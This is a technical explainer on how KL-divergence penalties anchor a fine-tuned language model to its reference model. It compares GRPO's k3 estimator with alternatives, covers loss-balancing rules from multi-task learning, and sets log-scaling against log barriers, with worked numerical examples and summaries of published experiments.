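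For k1, the first term is zero on average. The reference model's probability does not depend on the weights being trained, so ∇k1 equals ∇ln π(y), which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the exact gradient of the reverse KL. If k1 is put in the loss instead, it adds noise and does not anchor the model to the reference.

With k2 in the loss, the derivative is −ln r times ∇ln π(y). This matches what k1 contributes from the reward, so k2 has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. With k3 = r − 1 − ln r in the loss, as in GRPO, the coefficient of ∇ln π(y) is instead 1 − r, because a small increase in ln π lowers r by r times that increase. A positive coefficient lowers the sampled token's probability, and a negative one raises it.

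| r | New model's probability of the token, relative to the reference | −ln r (correct) | 1 − r (k3 in the loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times higher | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 times higher | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | twice as high | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | equal | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | half as high | −0.69 | −1 |
| 100 | 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 |

The two columns nearly agree when the models are close. Where the new model most overweights a token, the k3 coefficient levels off just below 1. At r = 0.01, the penalty's effective weight is about a fifth of the stated λ, and making the token another hundred times more likely barely increases the push against it. Taking the logarithm of the whole penalty also makes it level off, but through a different mechanism. Where the new model underweights a token a hundredfold, k3 pushes the token's probability up more than twenty times too strongly.

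Shah and colleagues show that, averaged over many samples, the k3 loss follows the gradient of the forward KL at each token, computed on text that the new model wrote. Developers who use it to penalise reverse KL are therefore penalising something close to forward KL instead.

Suppose the new model opens with "Sure" 99 per cent of the time. Averaged over many samples, the k3 loss pulls it back about eleven times as hard as the correct gradient would. But 99 per cent of that pull comes from the one reply in a hundred that still opens with "Sorry", where r is 99. About half of all 64-reply batches contain no "Sorry", and in those the coefficient on each reply is 0.99 when it should be 4.6. If "Sorry" falls to one reply in a million, almost no batch will contain one, so the k3 loss is least dependable when a refusal has nearly disappeared.

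Moving k3 into the reward is worse. The coefficient is then k3 itself, which is never negative. At r = 100 it is 94, so it pushes down a token that the new model already underuses. Averaged over samples, the result is the correct gradient minus the forward KL gradient. In the example of 99 per cent "Sure", the subtracted part is eleven times the size of the correct one, and the penalty drives the probability of "Sorry" to zero.

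Where the penalty is placed also affects how normalising the reward changes λ. Implementations of PPO, the algorithm behind much early work on human feedback, typically subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising, so both terms scale together. GRPO leaves the penalty out of the normalisation. Liu and colleagues give an extreme example in which a group of four answers has rewards alternating between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Normalising turns these into −0.87 and 0.87, magnifying a meaningless difference about 87,000 times while the penalty stays the same size. They suggest setting a minimum for the standard deviation used in normalising, such as 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1.

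### Whole answers and stale samples

Tang and Munos identify another error, which is to ignore that each token in an answer influences every later one. If "Sure" leads into 399 tokens that the reference model would hardly ever generate, a loss computed token by token penalises "Sure" only for its own log-ratio. With k1 in the reward, "Sure" is also penalised for the divergence that follows it.

Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole answer as one action, so it holds for the square of the summed log-ratio. Token-level code instead squares each token's log-ratio separately, which leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

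Applying k3 to whole answers is not a safe alternative. If each of 400 tokens has a log-probability 0.05 nats lower under the new model than under the reference, the log-ratios sum to 20 and r is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) addresses this problem for diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. It applies the penalty to whole answers and, after comparing the three estimators on Sudoku puzzles, adopts k2, whose coefficient in this example would be −20.

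Large training runs add another source of error, because the answers often come from a slightly older copy of the model. The program can correct for this by multiplying each term by w, the current model's probability of the token divided by the older copy's. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's penalty omits this factor. Including it, and differentiating through it, repairs more than the staleness. The derivative of w · k3 has the coefficient

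w · (k3 + 1 − r) = w · (−ln r).

The r that distorted the k3 loss cancels, even with fresh samples, where w equals 1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report of a large open model, describes using this correction. It says the uncorrected k3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that have become less likely under the new model than under the reference model, and that the resulting noise builds up and degrades later samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another correction, k3+, which reports the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2.

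Both repairs work token by token, so they still omit the effect of early tokens on later ones. An exact correction for whole answers would multiply all the token ratios, but Shah and colleagues warn that the product varies wildly for long answers.

### Results from training runs

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every answer came from the current model.

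| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable at several coefficients |
| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable |

The gradients explain most of this. The two stable versions pull towards the reference model, in one KL direction or the other. Noise probably explains the trouble with k1 in the loss, since on average k1 should have had the same effect as no penalty.

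Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was higher by an average of 6 per cent in relative terms on two mathematics tests, and by 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's advantage was larger on mathematics (16 per cent) than on science (4 per cent). In a separate comparison on Qwen, the team added each estimator to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. Both combinations beat k3 in the loss alone, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions. This is good evidence that the faulty gradient lowers the scores, rather than k3 itself.

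The team also trained with stale answers, using Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss kept training stable. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.005 was enough. With fresh answers, the penalty brought no such benefit. Lower coefficients gave better scores on MATH, and using no penalty gave the best results on a code-reasoning task.

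The version with k3 in the loss scored worse on science but stayed closer to the starting Qwen model, as measured by forward KL from that model. This fits the derivation, in which k3 in the loss reduces forward KL. The team says the measurement does not explain the difference in accuracy. A developer who wants to preserve the original model's rare behaviors might reasonably prefer the lower-scoring version.

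Liu and colleagues obtained a different ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.5, placing each estimator in the loss. With k1, the smaller model behaved almost as it did without a penalty, and the larger one ended further from the reference than it did without a penalty. Both models stayed closer to the reference with k2 than with k3, but scores were slightly lower with k2. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.6 per cent on mathematics with k2, 31.4 with k3 and 41.4 with no penalty, up from 19.0 before training.

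The authors recommend k2 because it keeps the model closer to the reference and makes training steadier. But both experiments compare the estimators at the same λ, where their penalties differ in strength. k2 may keep the model closer partly because its penalty is stronger, and a larger coefficient on k3 might have the same effect. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each estimator until the runs reached the same divergence, then compare task scores and the behaviour each model had kept. The scores Zhang and colleagues report don't settle the question either. Their methods beat GRPO on the 2025 AIME problems by 13 to 19 percentage points after 400 steps, but they also used different clipping limits and filtered the prompts by difficulty.

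The three papers agree that GRPO's original penalty does not follow the gradient of the intended reverse KL. Shah and colleagues advise using k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues accept either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, with a correction for stale samples. Zhang and colleagues allow either direction of KL and consider k3 a valid measure of divergence, provided each term has the right weight. For limiting drift over whole answers, k1 in the reward has the strongest case because it is the only option that includes the effect of early tokens without further correction. Developers usually have to select this option. In the training library veRL, for example, one setting moves the penalty into the reward and another chooses the estimator, so a published coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing both settings.

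## Scaling the two terms to equal size

Because so many coding choices change the strength of the penalty, some developers compute λ from the sizes of the two terms, so that neither dominates, instead of copying it from a published run. The rules for doing this come from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a photograph and estimating their distance. Those tasks all start with losses well above zero, but a divergence penalty usually starts at exactly zero, because the model is still identical to its reference. Applying the rules then means dividing by zero or by a number close to it.

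### Four rules

The simplest rule divides each loss by its average value before training:

total loss = L/L₀ + K/K₀,

where L₀ and K₀ are the initial task loss and KL divergence. Multiplying everything by L₀ gives the usual objective with λ = L₀/K₀.

A large loss can have a shallow slope, so another rule compares gradients instead:

λ = ‖∇L‖ / ‖∇K‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the norm, or length, of the gradient. The developer measures both norms at the start and then leaves λ alone.

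Other methods recompute this ratio throughout training. For n losses with gradients g₁ to gₙ, Crawshaw and Košecká (2021), in *SLAW*, give the weights

wᵢ = (n/‖gᵢ‖) / Σⱼ (1/‖gⱼ‖),

which make every weighted gradient equally long and keep the average weight at 1. Computing a separate gradient for each loss is slow, so their method estimates the norms from how much each loss has recently fluctuated. GradNorm, an older method, also gives extra weight to any task whose loss has fallen little from its value at the first step.

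Precision weighting treats each loss as a noisy measurement and trusts the noisier ones less. Subedi (2026), in *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, writes the standard objective for one loss as

½·e^(−s)·L + ½·s,

where s is a learned number, the logarithm of the estimated variance. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives e^(−s) = 1/L. At its optimum, then, the method divides each loss by its own current value, as Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, also derive. Applied to a task loss and a penalty, this makes the effective weight of the KL divergence L/K.

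### Why the penalty has no size at the start

A model that equals its reference sits at the minimum of K, where the slope is zero too. For a small change d in the parameters,

K ≈ ½ · dᵀF d and ∇K ≈ F d,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters. Doubling the change doubles the penalty's gradient and quadruples its value. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives an exact version for a correction u applied to a model as it generates text. For a given preceding text, the gradient of the next token's KL is F(u)·u, which is zero when u is zero.

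Reversing the KL does not help, because both directions have the same approximation near the start. This may be why Tang and Munos found that penalising either direction gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much the same trade-off between reward and divergence while divergence stayed low.

The table follows a model that initially gives the training answer with probability 0.1. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the log-odds of that answer by 0.001. The last two columns give the λ that a developer would get by comparing losses or gradients at that step.

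| Steps | Probability of the answer | Task loss | Reverse KL (nats) | λ from losses | λ from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.30 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 10 | 10.1% | 2.29 | 0.0000045 | 507,000 | 991 |
| 100 | 10.9% | 2.21 | 0.00047 | 4,660 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 1.46 | 0.073 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 3,000 | 69.1% | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The developer can instead wait a few steps, measure the ratio and freeze it, but the resulting λ depends heavily on when they measure. In this example, matching the gradients after 10 steps gives a λ of 991, and the answer's probability stays at 10.1 per cent. Matching them after 1,000 steps gives a λ of 4.3, and the probability stays at 23.2 per cent. The model stops exactly where the developer took the measurement because it has only one adjustable number, so the two gradients point in opposite directions and cancel when they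 are equal in size. Comparing losses after 1,000 steps gives a λ of 20, which pulls the probability back to about 14 per cent. In a real network the gradients rarely oppose each other exactly, so training would continue in some directions, but the strength of the anchoring would still depend on when the developer measured.

Rules that keep adjusting the weight don't strengthen the penalty as the model drifts, as a developer would want. Precision weighting at its optimum follows the "λ from losses" column, so its effective weight is enormous when the model has barely moved and falls to 0.37 once the model has drifted by one nat. Equalising the gradients at every step makes the penalty's pull equal to the task's whether the model has drifted by 0.001 nats or 10.

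Implementations avoid dividing by zero by setting a minimum for each gradient norm estimate, and this minimum can end up determining the weight. Crawshaw and Košecká use 0.00001. If the task's estimate is 0.1 and the penalty's is at the minimum, the penalty gets a weight of 1.9998 and the task 0.0002, so λ is 10,000. GradNorm's extra factor increases the penalty's weight further, because it compares each loss with its value at the first step and treats a KL divergence that rises from zero like a task that is failing to learn.

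Learning s gradually, as is usual in precision weighting, only delays the problem. While K is negligible, the slope of the loss with respect to s is ½, so s keeps falling and the weight e^(−s) keeps growing. If s starts at 0 and falls by 0.001 per step, the weight is 2.7 after 1,000 steps and 22,000 after 10,000, regardless of how much drift the developer would tolerate.

Learned precision can work badly when losses have very different scales, even between ordinary tasks. Subedi multiplied losses by up to 1,000 in a synthetic test, and the method's score fell from 0.780 to 0.637. Subedi's remedy, which limits s to a range calculated from the current batch's losses, kept the score steady. With a task loss and a penalty, however, that range lets the ratio of weights reach (L/K)^1.1, which is about 1.9 million after 10 steps in the example.

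### Division by initial means in a case where it works

Dividing by initial values is reasonable when the KL divergence does not start at zero. In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on NVIDIA and AMD chips. The chips add numbers in different orders and round differently, so fewer than one in ten of the raw output scores from Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model, were identical on both. The team then trained a small adapter on the AMD outputs to bring them closer to the NVIDIA ones.

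Their objective combined forward KL with three other measures of mismatch, one based on squared differences between the scores and two on the gaps between leading tokens. They divided each loss by its average value, measured before training. For KL, that average was 0.00814 nats for Jais and 0.000638 for a second model, OLMoE, so the division multiplied the KL term by 123 for Jais and 1,567 for OLMoE. These averages could serve as divisors because the reference was the NVIDIA run, which differed from the AMD run before training began. All four losses measured an existing error that the adapter was supposed to reduce. Had the team used the untrained AMD model as the reference, the initial KL would have been zero, because repeated runs on the same vendor's hardware matched bit for bit.

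The adapter still failed, as all seven sets of weights that Fuadi and colleagues tried raised the KL divergence on held-out responses. For Jais it rose from 0.00708 nats to between 0.00716 and 0.00743. Giving KL 70 per cent of the weight produced 0.00738, slightly worse than the 0.00719 with 10 per cent. They attribute the failure to the mismatch itself, which behaves like rounding noise that an adapter can't predict, so the result is not evidence against the normalisation.

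These measurements do suggest a problem for ordinary fine-tuning. If a developer computes the reference probabilities on one vendor's chips and trains on another's, rounding errors will put K₀ slightly above zero. The division will then run without raising an error, but the resulting λ will depend on those rounding errors. With an initial task loss of 2 and the two averages above, λ would be about 246 for Jais and 3,135 for OLMoE.

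### Matching gradients once and freezing λ

Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, give a good reason not to keep re-matching the sizes of the two terms. Image generators often produce better pictures when a large language model first rewrites the user's prompt. The team trained the generator's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, to get the same benefit from the original prompt. The main loss compared the generator's behaviour under the original and rewritten prompts. An auxiliary loss trained spare positions in the encoder's output to represent the words the rewrite would add.

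One rule sets λ to the ratio of the two gradient norms, averaged over the first training batches, and keeps it fixed. This gave 0.027 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 3.08 for FLUX.2-klein and 0.162 for Qwen-Image-2.1. The rule was useful here because using the Stable Diffusion value for FLUX.2-klein would have made the weighted auxiliary gradient over a hundred times smaller than the main one.

The team froze λ because the auxiliary gradient shrinks as the encoder learns the added words, so a weight that kept the gradients equal would grow until the auxiliary loss dominated. In one version of the loss on Qwen-Image-2.1, the auxiliary gradient fell 80-fold within 50 steps, as the spare positions all moved towards a direction that the encodings of most words share. This lowered the loss even though the positions didn't represent the right words. Re-matching the gradients would have raised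 the weight about 80-fold if the main gradient had stayed the same.

Making the two gradients exactly equal also mattered little. On Stable Diffusion, the weighted auxiliary gradient was between 1.2 and 2 times the main one at four later checkpoints. Halving λ brought the ratio closer to 1 but made no significant difference to the scores for how well images matched their prompts. Doubling λ raised the ratio to between 2.8 and 5 and lowered those scores by just under one percentage point. The 90 per cent confidence interval for λ ran from 0.018 to 0.038, so the method gives little more than a rough order of magnitude for λ.

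An anchor's loss is at its minimum before the first step, so its gradient is zero. This is the state that made Abdulrahman and colleagues avoid adaptive weights. λ therefore can't be frozen at that point, and freezing it later brings back the arbitrary choice of when to measure.

### What Adam changes

Most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which already does some rescaling. For each parameter θ, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and applies

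θ ← θ − γ · m / (√v + ε),

where γ is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the whole objective by 100 multiplies both m and √v by 100, so the update barely changes. Small differences remain because of ε, and because many programs shorten any gradient above a fixed length before passing it to Adam. A multiplier that changes during training does not cancel fully either, since the averages still contain gradients from earlier steps.

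The ratio between the terms does not cancel, because each parameter receives the combined gradient ∇L + λ∇K, and changing λ can reverse that gradient's sign. After 1,000 steps in the earlier example, the task gradient is −0.77 and the penalty gradient is 0.18. With λ at 2, the sum is −0.41 and training continues towards the new answer, but with λ at 10, the sum is 1.01 and training turns back towards the reference.

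Adam can also hide a badly chosen λ. At λ = 1,000, plain gradient descent would take a step about 230 times longer than it would for the task loss alone, and the run would probably diverge. Adam keeps the step near its normal length but points it back toward the reference model, so the run looks stable while the model learns almost nothing.

Elich and colleagues prove that a loss's weight cancels for parameters that serve only that loss, such as the separate output layers of a vision network. An anchored language model has no such parameters, because the task loss and the penalty act on the same ones. The weights would cancel everywhere if each loss had its own Adam optimiser. This usually improved results in the team's vision experiments, but with a divergence penalty it would leave λ with almost no effect, so values of 0.001 and 1,000 would produce almost the same training.

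### What equal size can justify

Making the terms similar in size is a numerical convenience. It can reveal that one loss is thousands of times smaller than the other, perhaps because the code averages where it should sum, and it can give a starting point for a search over λ. As the three image generators show, this can save a lot of trial and error when both losses start well above zero.

Scaling the two terms to equal size can't justify a claim that the model will stay within some distance of its reference. None of the four formulas specifies how much divergence is acceptable. They use the current or initial sizes of the losses, which depend on the task, the learning rate and the time of measurement. The same run therefore gives the same λ whether the developer would tolerate 0.1 nats of divergence or 5.

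Dividing the penalty by a tolerated divergence δ, instead of by its own initial value, at least brings that preference into the formula:

total loss = L/L₀ + K/δ.

This never divides by zero, and it gives one unit of penalty a meaning. But δ still only sets a fixed weight on the penalty. In the example, setting δ to 0.1 nats makes λ equal to 23, and the model settles at a divergence of about 0.006 nats, far below the tolerance, with the answer's probability at only 13 per cent. The same δ would give a different result on an easier or harder task.

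## Taking the logarithm of the penalty

Another way to keep one term from swamping the other is log-scaling, which replaces the KL divergence with its logarithm before adding it to the task loss. Divergences of 0.001 and 10 nats then become −6.9 and 2.3, which are similar in size. But log-scaling does not preserve a limit on drift, which requires a penalty that pulls the model back harder as it moves away from its reference. With log-scaling, the pull is extremely strong when the model is close to its reference and weak once it has moved away.

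### How the weight changes with drift

The divergence K is zero at the start of training and zero has no logarithm, so the code has to add a small constant ε:

total loss = L + λ · ln(K + ε).

Its gradient is

∇L + [ λ / (K + ε) ] · ∇K.

The effective weight is therefore λ/(K + ε), which changes at every step. A common variant, ln(1 + K), sets ε to 1. The table gives the effective weights for λ = 1.

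| KL (nats) | Plain penalty, K | ln(K + ε), with ε = 10⁻⁸ | ln(1 + K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Close to the reference, the pull of a plain penalty doubles when the parameters' distance from the reference doubles. The pull of ln(K + ε) instead halves, once K is well above ε. Ma and colleagues note that an ordinary KL penalty may have little influence on training while the deviation is small, whereas the logarithmic penalty has its greatest influence there.

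The earlier supervised fine-tuning example, where each step raised the log-odds of an answer by 0.001, shows how abrupt this is. After one step, K is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats. With λ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the penalty's gradient is then about 1,800 times as large as the task loss's gradient and points in the opposite direction.

Setting ε to 1 removes the spike but still lets the penalty's weight fade as the model drifts. The weight of ln(1 + K) starts at λ, as with a plain penalty, and has halved by the time the model has drifted one nat. A developer who prefers to set a divergence budget δ might use ln(1 + K/δ), whose effective weight, λ/(δ + K), falls to half its starting value when K reaches δ. Without the 1, δ would have no effect on the gradient, because ln(K/δ) equals ln K − ln δ and ln δ is a constant.

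It also matters whether the code takes the logarithm before or after averaging. Suppose a batch has ten prompts, and the model has drifted by 0.01 nats on nine of them and by 4 nats on the tenth, a harmful request it used to refuse. The logarithm of the average weights all ten prompts equally, while the average of the logarithms gives the tenth 1/400 of the weight of each of the others. The logarithm of the average still has a similar effect across batches, though, giving a batch with little drift more weight than one with a lot. If the code estimates K with the plain log-ratio, k1, a batch average can be negative, which leaves the logarithm undefined.

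When the k3 estimator is in the loss, its pull also levels off, but separately for each token, depending on how much the new model overweights it. The logarithm weakens the pull on every token at once, including tokens that have just begun to change.

### Taking the logarithm of the task loss

Some code applies the logarithm to the task loss as well, or only to the task loss. In the second case, the gradient of ln L + λK is ∇L/L + λ∇K, which points in the same direction as ∇L + λL · ∇K. The penalty's effective weight is therefore λ times the current task loss, so the anchoring weakens as the model learns and almost disappears if the model fits its examples almost perfectly. If the probability of a training answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent, its cross-entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.105 nats and the effective weight falls 22-fold.

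With logarithms on both terms, the penalty's effective weight relative to the task loss is λL/K, which shrinks as learning lowers the task loss L and as drift raises the penalty K. Precision weighting gives the same ratio, because at the best value of s its objective for one loss becomes ½ + ½·ln L. Taking the logarithm of the task loss is rarely considered in reinforcement learning, because the negative of a positive reward has no real logarithm.

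### A one-parameter illustration

A made-up problem with one parameter, θ, shows where training settles. The reference model is at θ = 0 and the task is best served at θ = a. Let

L = (θ − a)²/2, K = θ²/2, λ = 1.

Without a penalty the model ends at a. The plain penalty gives the condition θ − a + θ = 0, so the model stops halfway, at a/2, with a quarter of the divergence it would otherwise have had. For ln(K + ε) with a tiny ε, the condition away from zero becomes

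θ − a + 2/θ = 0, or θ² − aθ + 2 = 0,

which has solutions only when a is at least 2.83. There is also a resting point very close to zero, at about θ = aε. The table gives the divergence at each resting point.

| a | No penalty | Plain penalty | ln(1 + K) | ln(K + ε), near the reference | ln(K + ε), far from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 | about 0 | none |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.78 | 1.6 | about 0 | none |
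| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | about 0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 12.5 | 48 | about 0 | 48 |

At a = 2.5, the penalty ln(K + ε) keeps the model at the reference, so it learns nothing. At a = 4, the equation has two solutions, 0.59 and 3.41. The total loss has a local maximum at 0.59, so training moves the model away from that point until it ends either next to the reference or at 3.41. At 3.41, the divergence is nearly three times what the plain penalty allows.

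Which of the two resting points the model reaches depends on settings that a developer would not expect to control drift. With ε at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent from the reference stops at θ = 0.04. With the same ε and a learning rate of 0.2, the first step moves θ to 0.8, past the hump, and training continues to about 3.4. Raising ε above about 0.036 has the same effect even with small steps, because it removes the resting point near the reference.

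Training may settle at the resting point with the higher total loss. At a = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the total loss is about 31.6 near the reference and 3.9 at the far point, yet small steps leave the model near the reference. Shrinking ε further lowers the loss near the reference without limit. At ε = 0, the untrained model would have a total loss of minus infinity, so learning could not improve on it.

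ln(1 + K) behaves more predictably here, with one resting point at every a, although a second can appear if λ is above 8. But its hold slackens as the task demands more change. The model keeps 28 per cent of its unpenalised divergence at a = 1 and 96 per cent at a = 10, where the plain penalty keeps a quarter in both cases.

Taking the logarithm of the task loss alone gives a stranger pattern. When a = 4, small steps from the reference stop at θ = 0.59, with a divergence of 0.17. When a = 2.5, the task requires less change, yet the model goes all the way to a, with a divergence of 3.1. The task loss starts lower in this case, so the anchor starts weaker, and the anchor vanishes as the fit becomes perfect.

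Real networks have millions of parameters and noisy gradients, and their divergence is a simple square only near the reference. The two-outcome case from reinforcement learning, with a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, is a little closer to practice. In that case, a plain penalty can hold the model at any success rate above 10 per cent, given the right λ. With ln(K + ε) and a tiny ε, the model stays at about 10 per cent for any λ above 0.40. For smaller λ, a second resting point appears, always at a success rate of about 90 per cent or more and a divergence of at least 1.75 nats, out of a possible 2.30, so the model cannot settle between about 10 and 90 per cent. At λ = 0.25, for example, the resting points are at 10 and 99.9 per cent, with the hump between them at 53 per cent.

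### The same limit, a different penalty

K ≤ δ and ln K ≤ ln δ hold for exactly the same models, so minimising the task loss under either constraint gives the same answer. The logarithm's large effect comes from turning the constraint into a fixed penalty.

In the illustration with a = 4 and a budget of 1 nat, the best permitted model is at θ = 1.41, where K is 1. Training with a plain penalty settles there when λ = 1.83. Because K is 1 at that point, the logarithmic penalty's gradient also cancels the task's when λ = 1.83, but the point is now the top of the hump. A model placed there would slide back to the reference or out to θ = 2.59, where the divergence is 3.3 nats. Changing λ doesn't help, because the far resting point is always at least halfway from the reference to a, where the divergence is 2 nats. With a tiny ε, the developer can therefore only get a divergence of almost nothing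 or of at least 2 nats.

Taking the logarithm rules out some stable compromises that a plain penalty can reach, and it adds none. Wherever a log-penalised model settles, its gradients satisfy ∇L + w∇K = 0 with w = λ/(K + ε), so a plain penalty with coefficient w would hold the model at the same point.

A logarithm can enforce a budget if it acts on the room left rather than on the divergence so far. This is the log barrier:

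total loss = L − μ · ln(δ − K).

The barrier's effective weight is μ/(δ − K), which grows without bound as K approaches δ. With δ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 at the reference model, 1 at 0.9 nats and 10 at 0.99 nats. In the illustration, the model settles at 0.89 nats for a = 2.5, 0.95 for a = 4 and 0.98 for a = 10. The barrier keeps K under 1 nat, whereas log-scaling allowed 48, and the developer did not have to find a new coefficient for each task.

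The number μ controls how close the model can get to the limit. *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard result for convex problems, where any stationary point is optimal. With a single constraint, the task loss ends at most μ above the lowest value the budget permits. At a = 4 the gap is 0.098, just below the bound of 0.1. Neural networks are not convex, so the result is only a guide for them.

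A smaller μ gives a tighter fit but makes the problem harder, because the gradient then changes very quickly near the limit. *CSPO* (2026) makes the same point about interior-point policy optimisation, which puts log barriers on the costs an agent may incur. *L3Ms* (2024), which treats language-model fine-tuning as a constrained problem, starts with a larger μ, trains, multiplies μ by a number below one, and trains again from where it stopped. Starting with a very small μ made training unstable.

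Standard barriers also need a starting point inside the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Kervadec and colleagues say that finding one for a deep network is hard, and that this may be why so few people use barriers there. With anchoring, a model that starts as a copy of its reference has K = 0. That value breaks size-matching and log-scaling, but it is inside any budget, so the barrier is easy to start.

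Staying inside the limit is harder. At a = 10, a first step with a learning rate of 0.2 would take the model to a divergence of 2 nats, twice the budget, and the next loss would be undefined. A noisy estimate of K can also make the loss undefined while the true divergence is still acceptable. Kervadec and colleagues propose replacing the curve with a straight line just before the limit. With t = 1/μ, their version follows the barrier until K is within 1/t² of δ and then continues with slope t. It is defined everywhere, so ordinary training can recover from an overshoot.

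This also means that the limit is no longer absolute. With t = 10, the effective weight cannot exceed 10. Keeping the model in the illustration at 1 nat takes a weight of 6.1 when a is 10, which the line can supply. When a is 20 it would take 13.1, so the model instead settles at 1.65 nats, where the barrier acts as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 10.

Kervadec and colleagues tested the extension on image segmentation, limiting the size and position of the region a network could mark. On one prostate-scan task where several constraints competed, their method had an overlap score of 0.81 out of 1. A penalty that applied only outside the limits scored zero, as did two methods that adjusted multipliers during training. The barrier added at most 5 per cent to training time. These results show that barriers can work with stochastic training, though none of the constraints was a KL divergence.

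*A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) puts a barrier on KL by adding μ · ln(δ − KL) to the reward objective. This KL measures the distance from the policy before the latest round of updates rather than from a fixed reference, so the barrier limits the size of each update but not the total change over many updates. Zeng and Zhang found KL insufficiently robust in practice and replaced it with the squared difference between the square roots of an action's old and new probabilities.

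With μ = 1 and δ = 0.5, their method beat standard PPO on 34 of 49 Atari games when scored by reward in the last 100 episodes, and on 27 when scored by reward over all of training. The limit was loose, since an action's probability could rise from 1 per cent to 65 per cent before reaching it. The scores are evidence that a barrier need not hurt learning, but they provide little evidence about whether one preserves earlier behaviour.

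### Why multi-task learning uses logarithms

Log-scaling has worked better in multi-task learning, the field it comes from. A network trained to label the objects in a photograph, estimate their distance and predict which way surfaces face has three losses in unrelated units. *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when these losses are simply added, the other two dominate and the network learns surface direction poorly. Taking the logarithm of each loss divides its gradient by the loss itself, so a loss no longer has more influence because it is measured in larger numbers. Adding this step to six existing methods for combining gradients improved all of them on a set of indoor scenes. The algorithm includes an ε of 10⁻⁸, which has little effect in this setting because the losses stay well above it.

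An older method uses the same idea without taking a logarithm. *MultiNet++* (Chennupati, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the n losses together and takes the nth root, which gives a geometric mean whose logarithm is the average of the losses' logarithms. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, a network trained for segmentation and depth scored 79.1 per cent on segmentation with the geometric mean and 73.8 per cent with equal weights. Its depth scores were 60.2 and 59.4, respectively.

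The method fails badly when one of the losses is a divergence from the starting model. The geometric mean of L and K, √(LK), is zero before training begins, however poor the model is at the task, and zero is its lowest possible value. In the illustration with a = 4, it equals |θ| · |θ − 4|/2, which is zero at the reference and at θ = 4. Between those points it is highest at the midpoint, which is the even compromise. A model that learns nothing and a model that ignores its reference therefore both minimize the objective.

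Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, prove that a certain kind of indifference to scale requires a logarithm. Their method applies one increasing function ψ to every loss, then measures how far the model is from one that would do better on all the tasks at once. They ask that multiplying any loss by a positive constant should change the final objective by no more than a constant. For two positive values x and y of the same loss, and any multiplier c, this requires

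ψ(cx) − ψ(cy) = ψ(x) − ψ(y).

If we set y to 1 and write f(x) for ψ(x) − ψ(1), the condition becomes f(cx) = f(x) + f(c). The only smooth increasing functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of the logarithm.

Experiments support the theorem's practical value for ordinary tasks. On a synthetic problem with two losses, Chen and colleagues changed the ratio of their scales seven times, from 1:100 to 100:1. The final losses had a variance of 57 with equal weights and 0.02 with the logarithmic method. On the indoor scenes, the average score was 2.8 per cent lower with untransformed losses than with logarithms, and 1.6 per cent lower with square roots.

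A third alternative, the inverse hyperbolic sine of L/0.01, came within 0.07 per cent. This function is nearly linear for losses far below 0.01 and nearly logarithmic for losses far above it, so giving up exact scale invariance does little harm. Unlike the logarithm, it is finite at zero. Applied to a divergence K, it would be another anchor that fades, with an effective weight of 100λ at the reference and about λ/K once K is far above 0.01.

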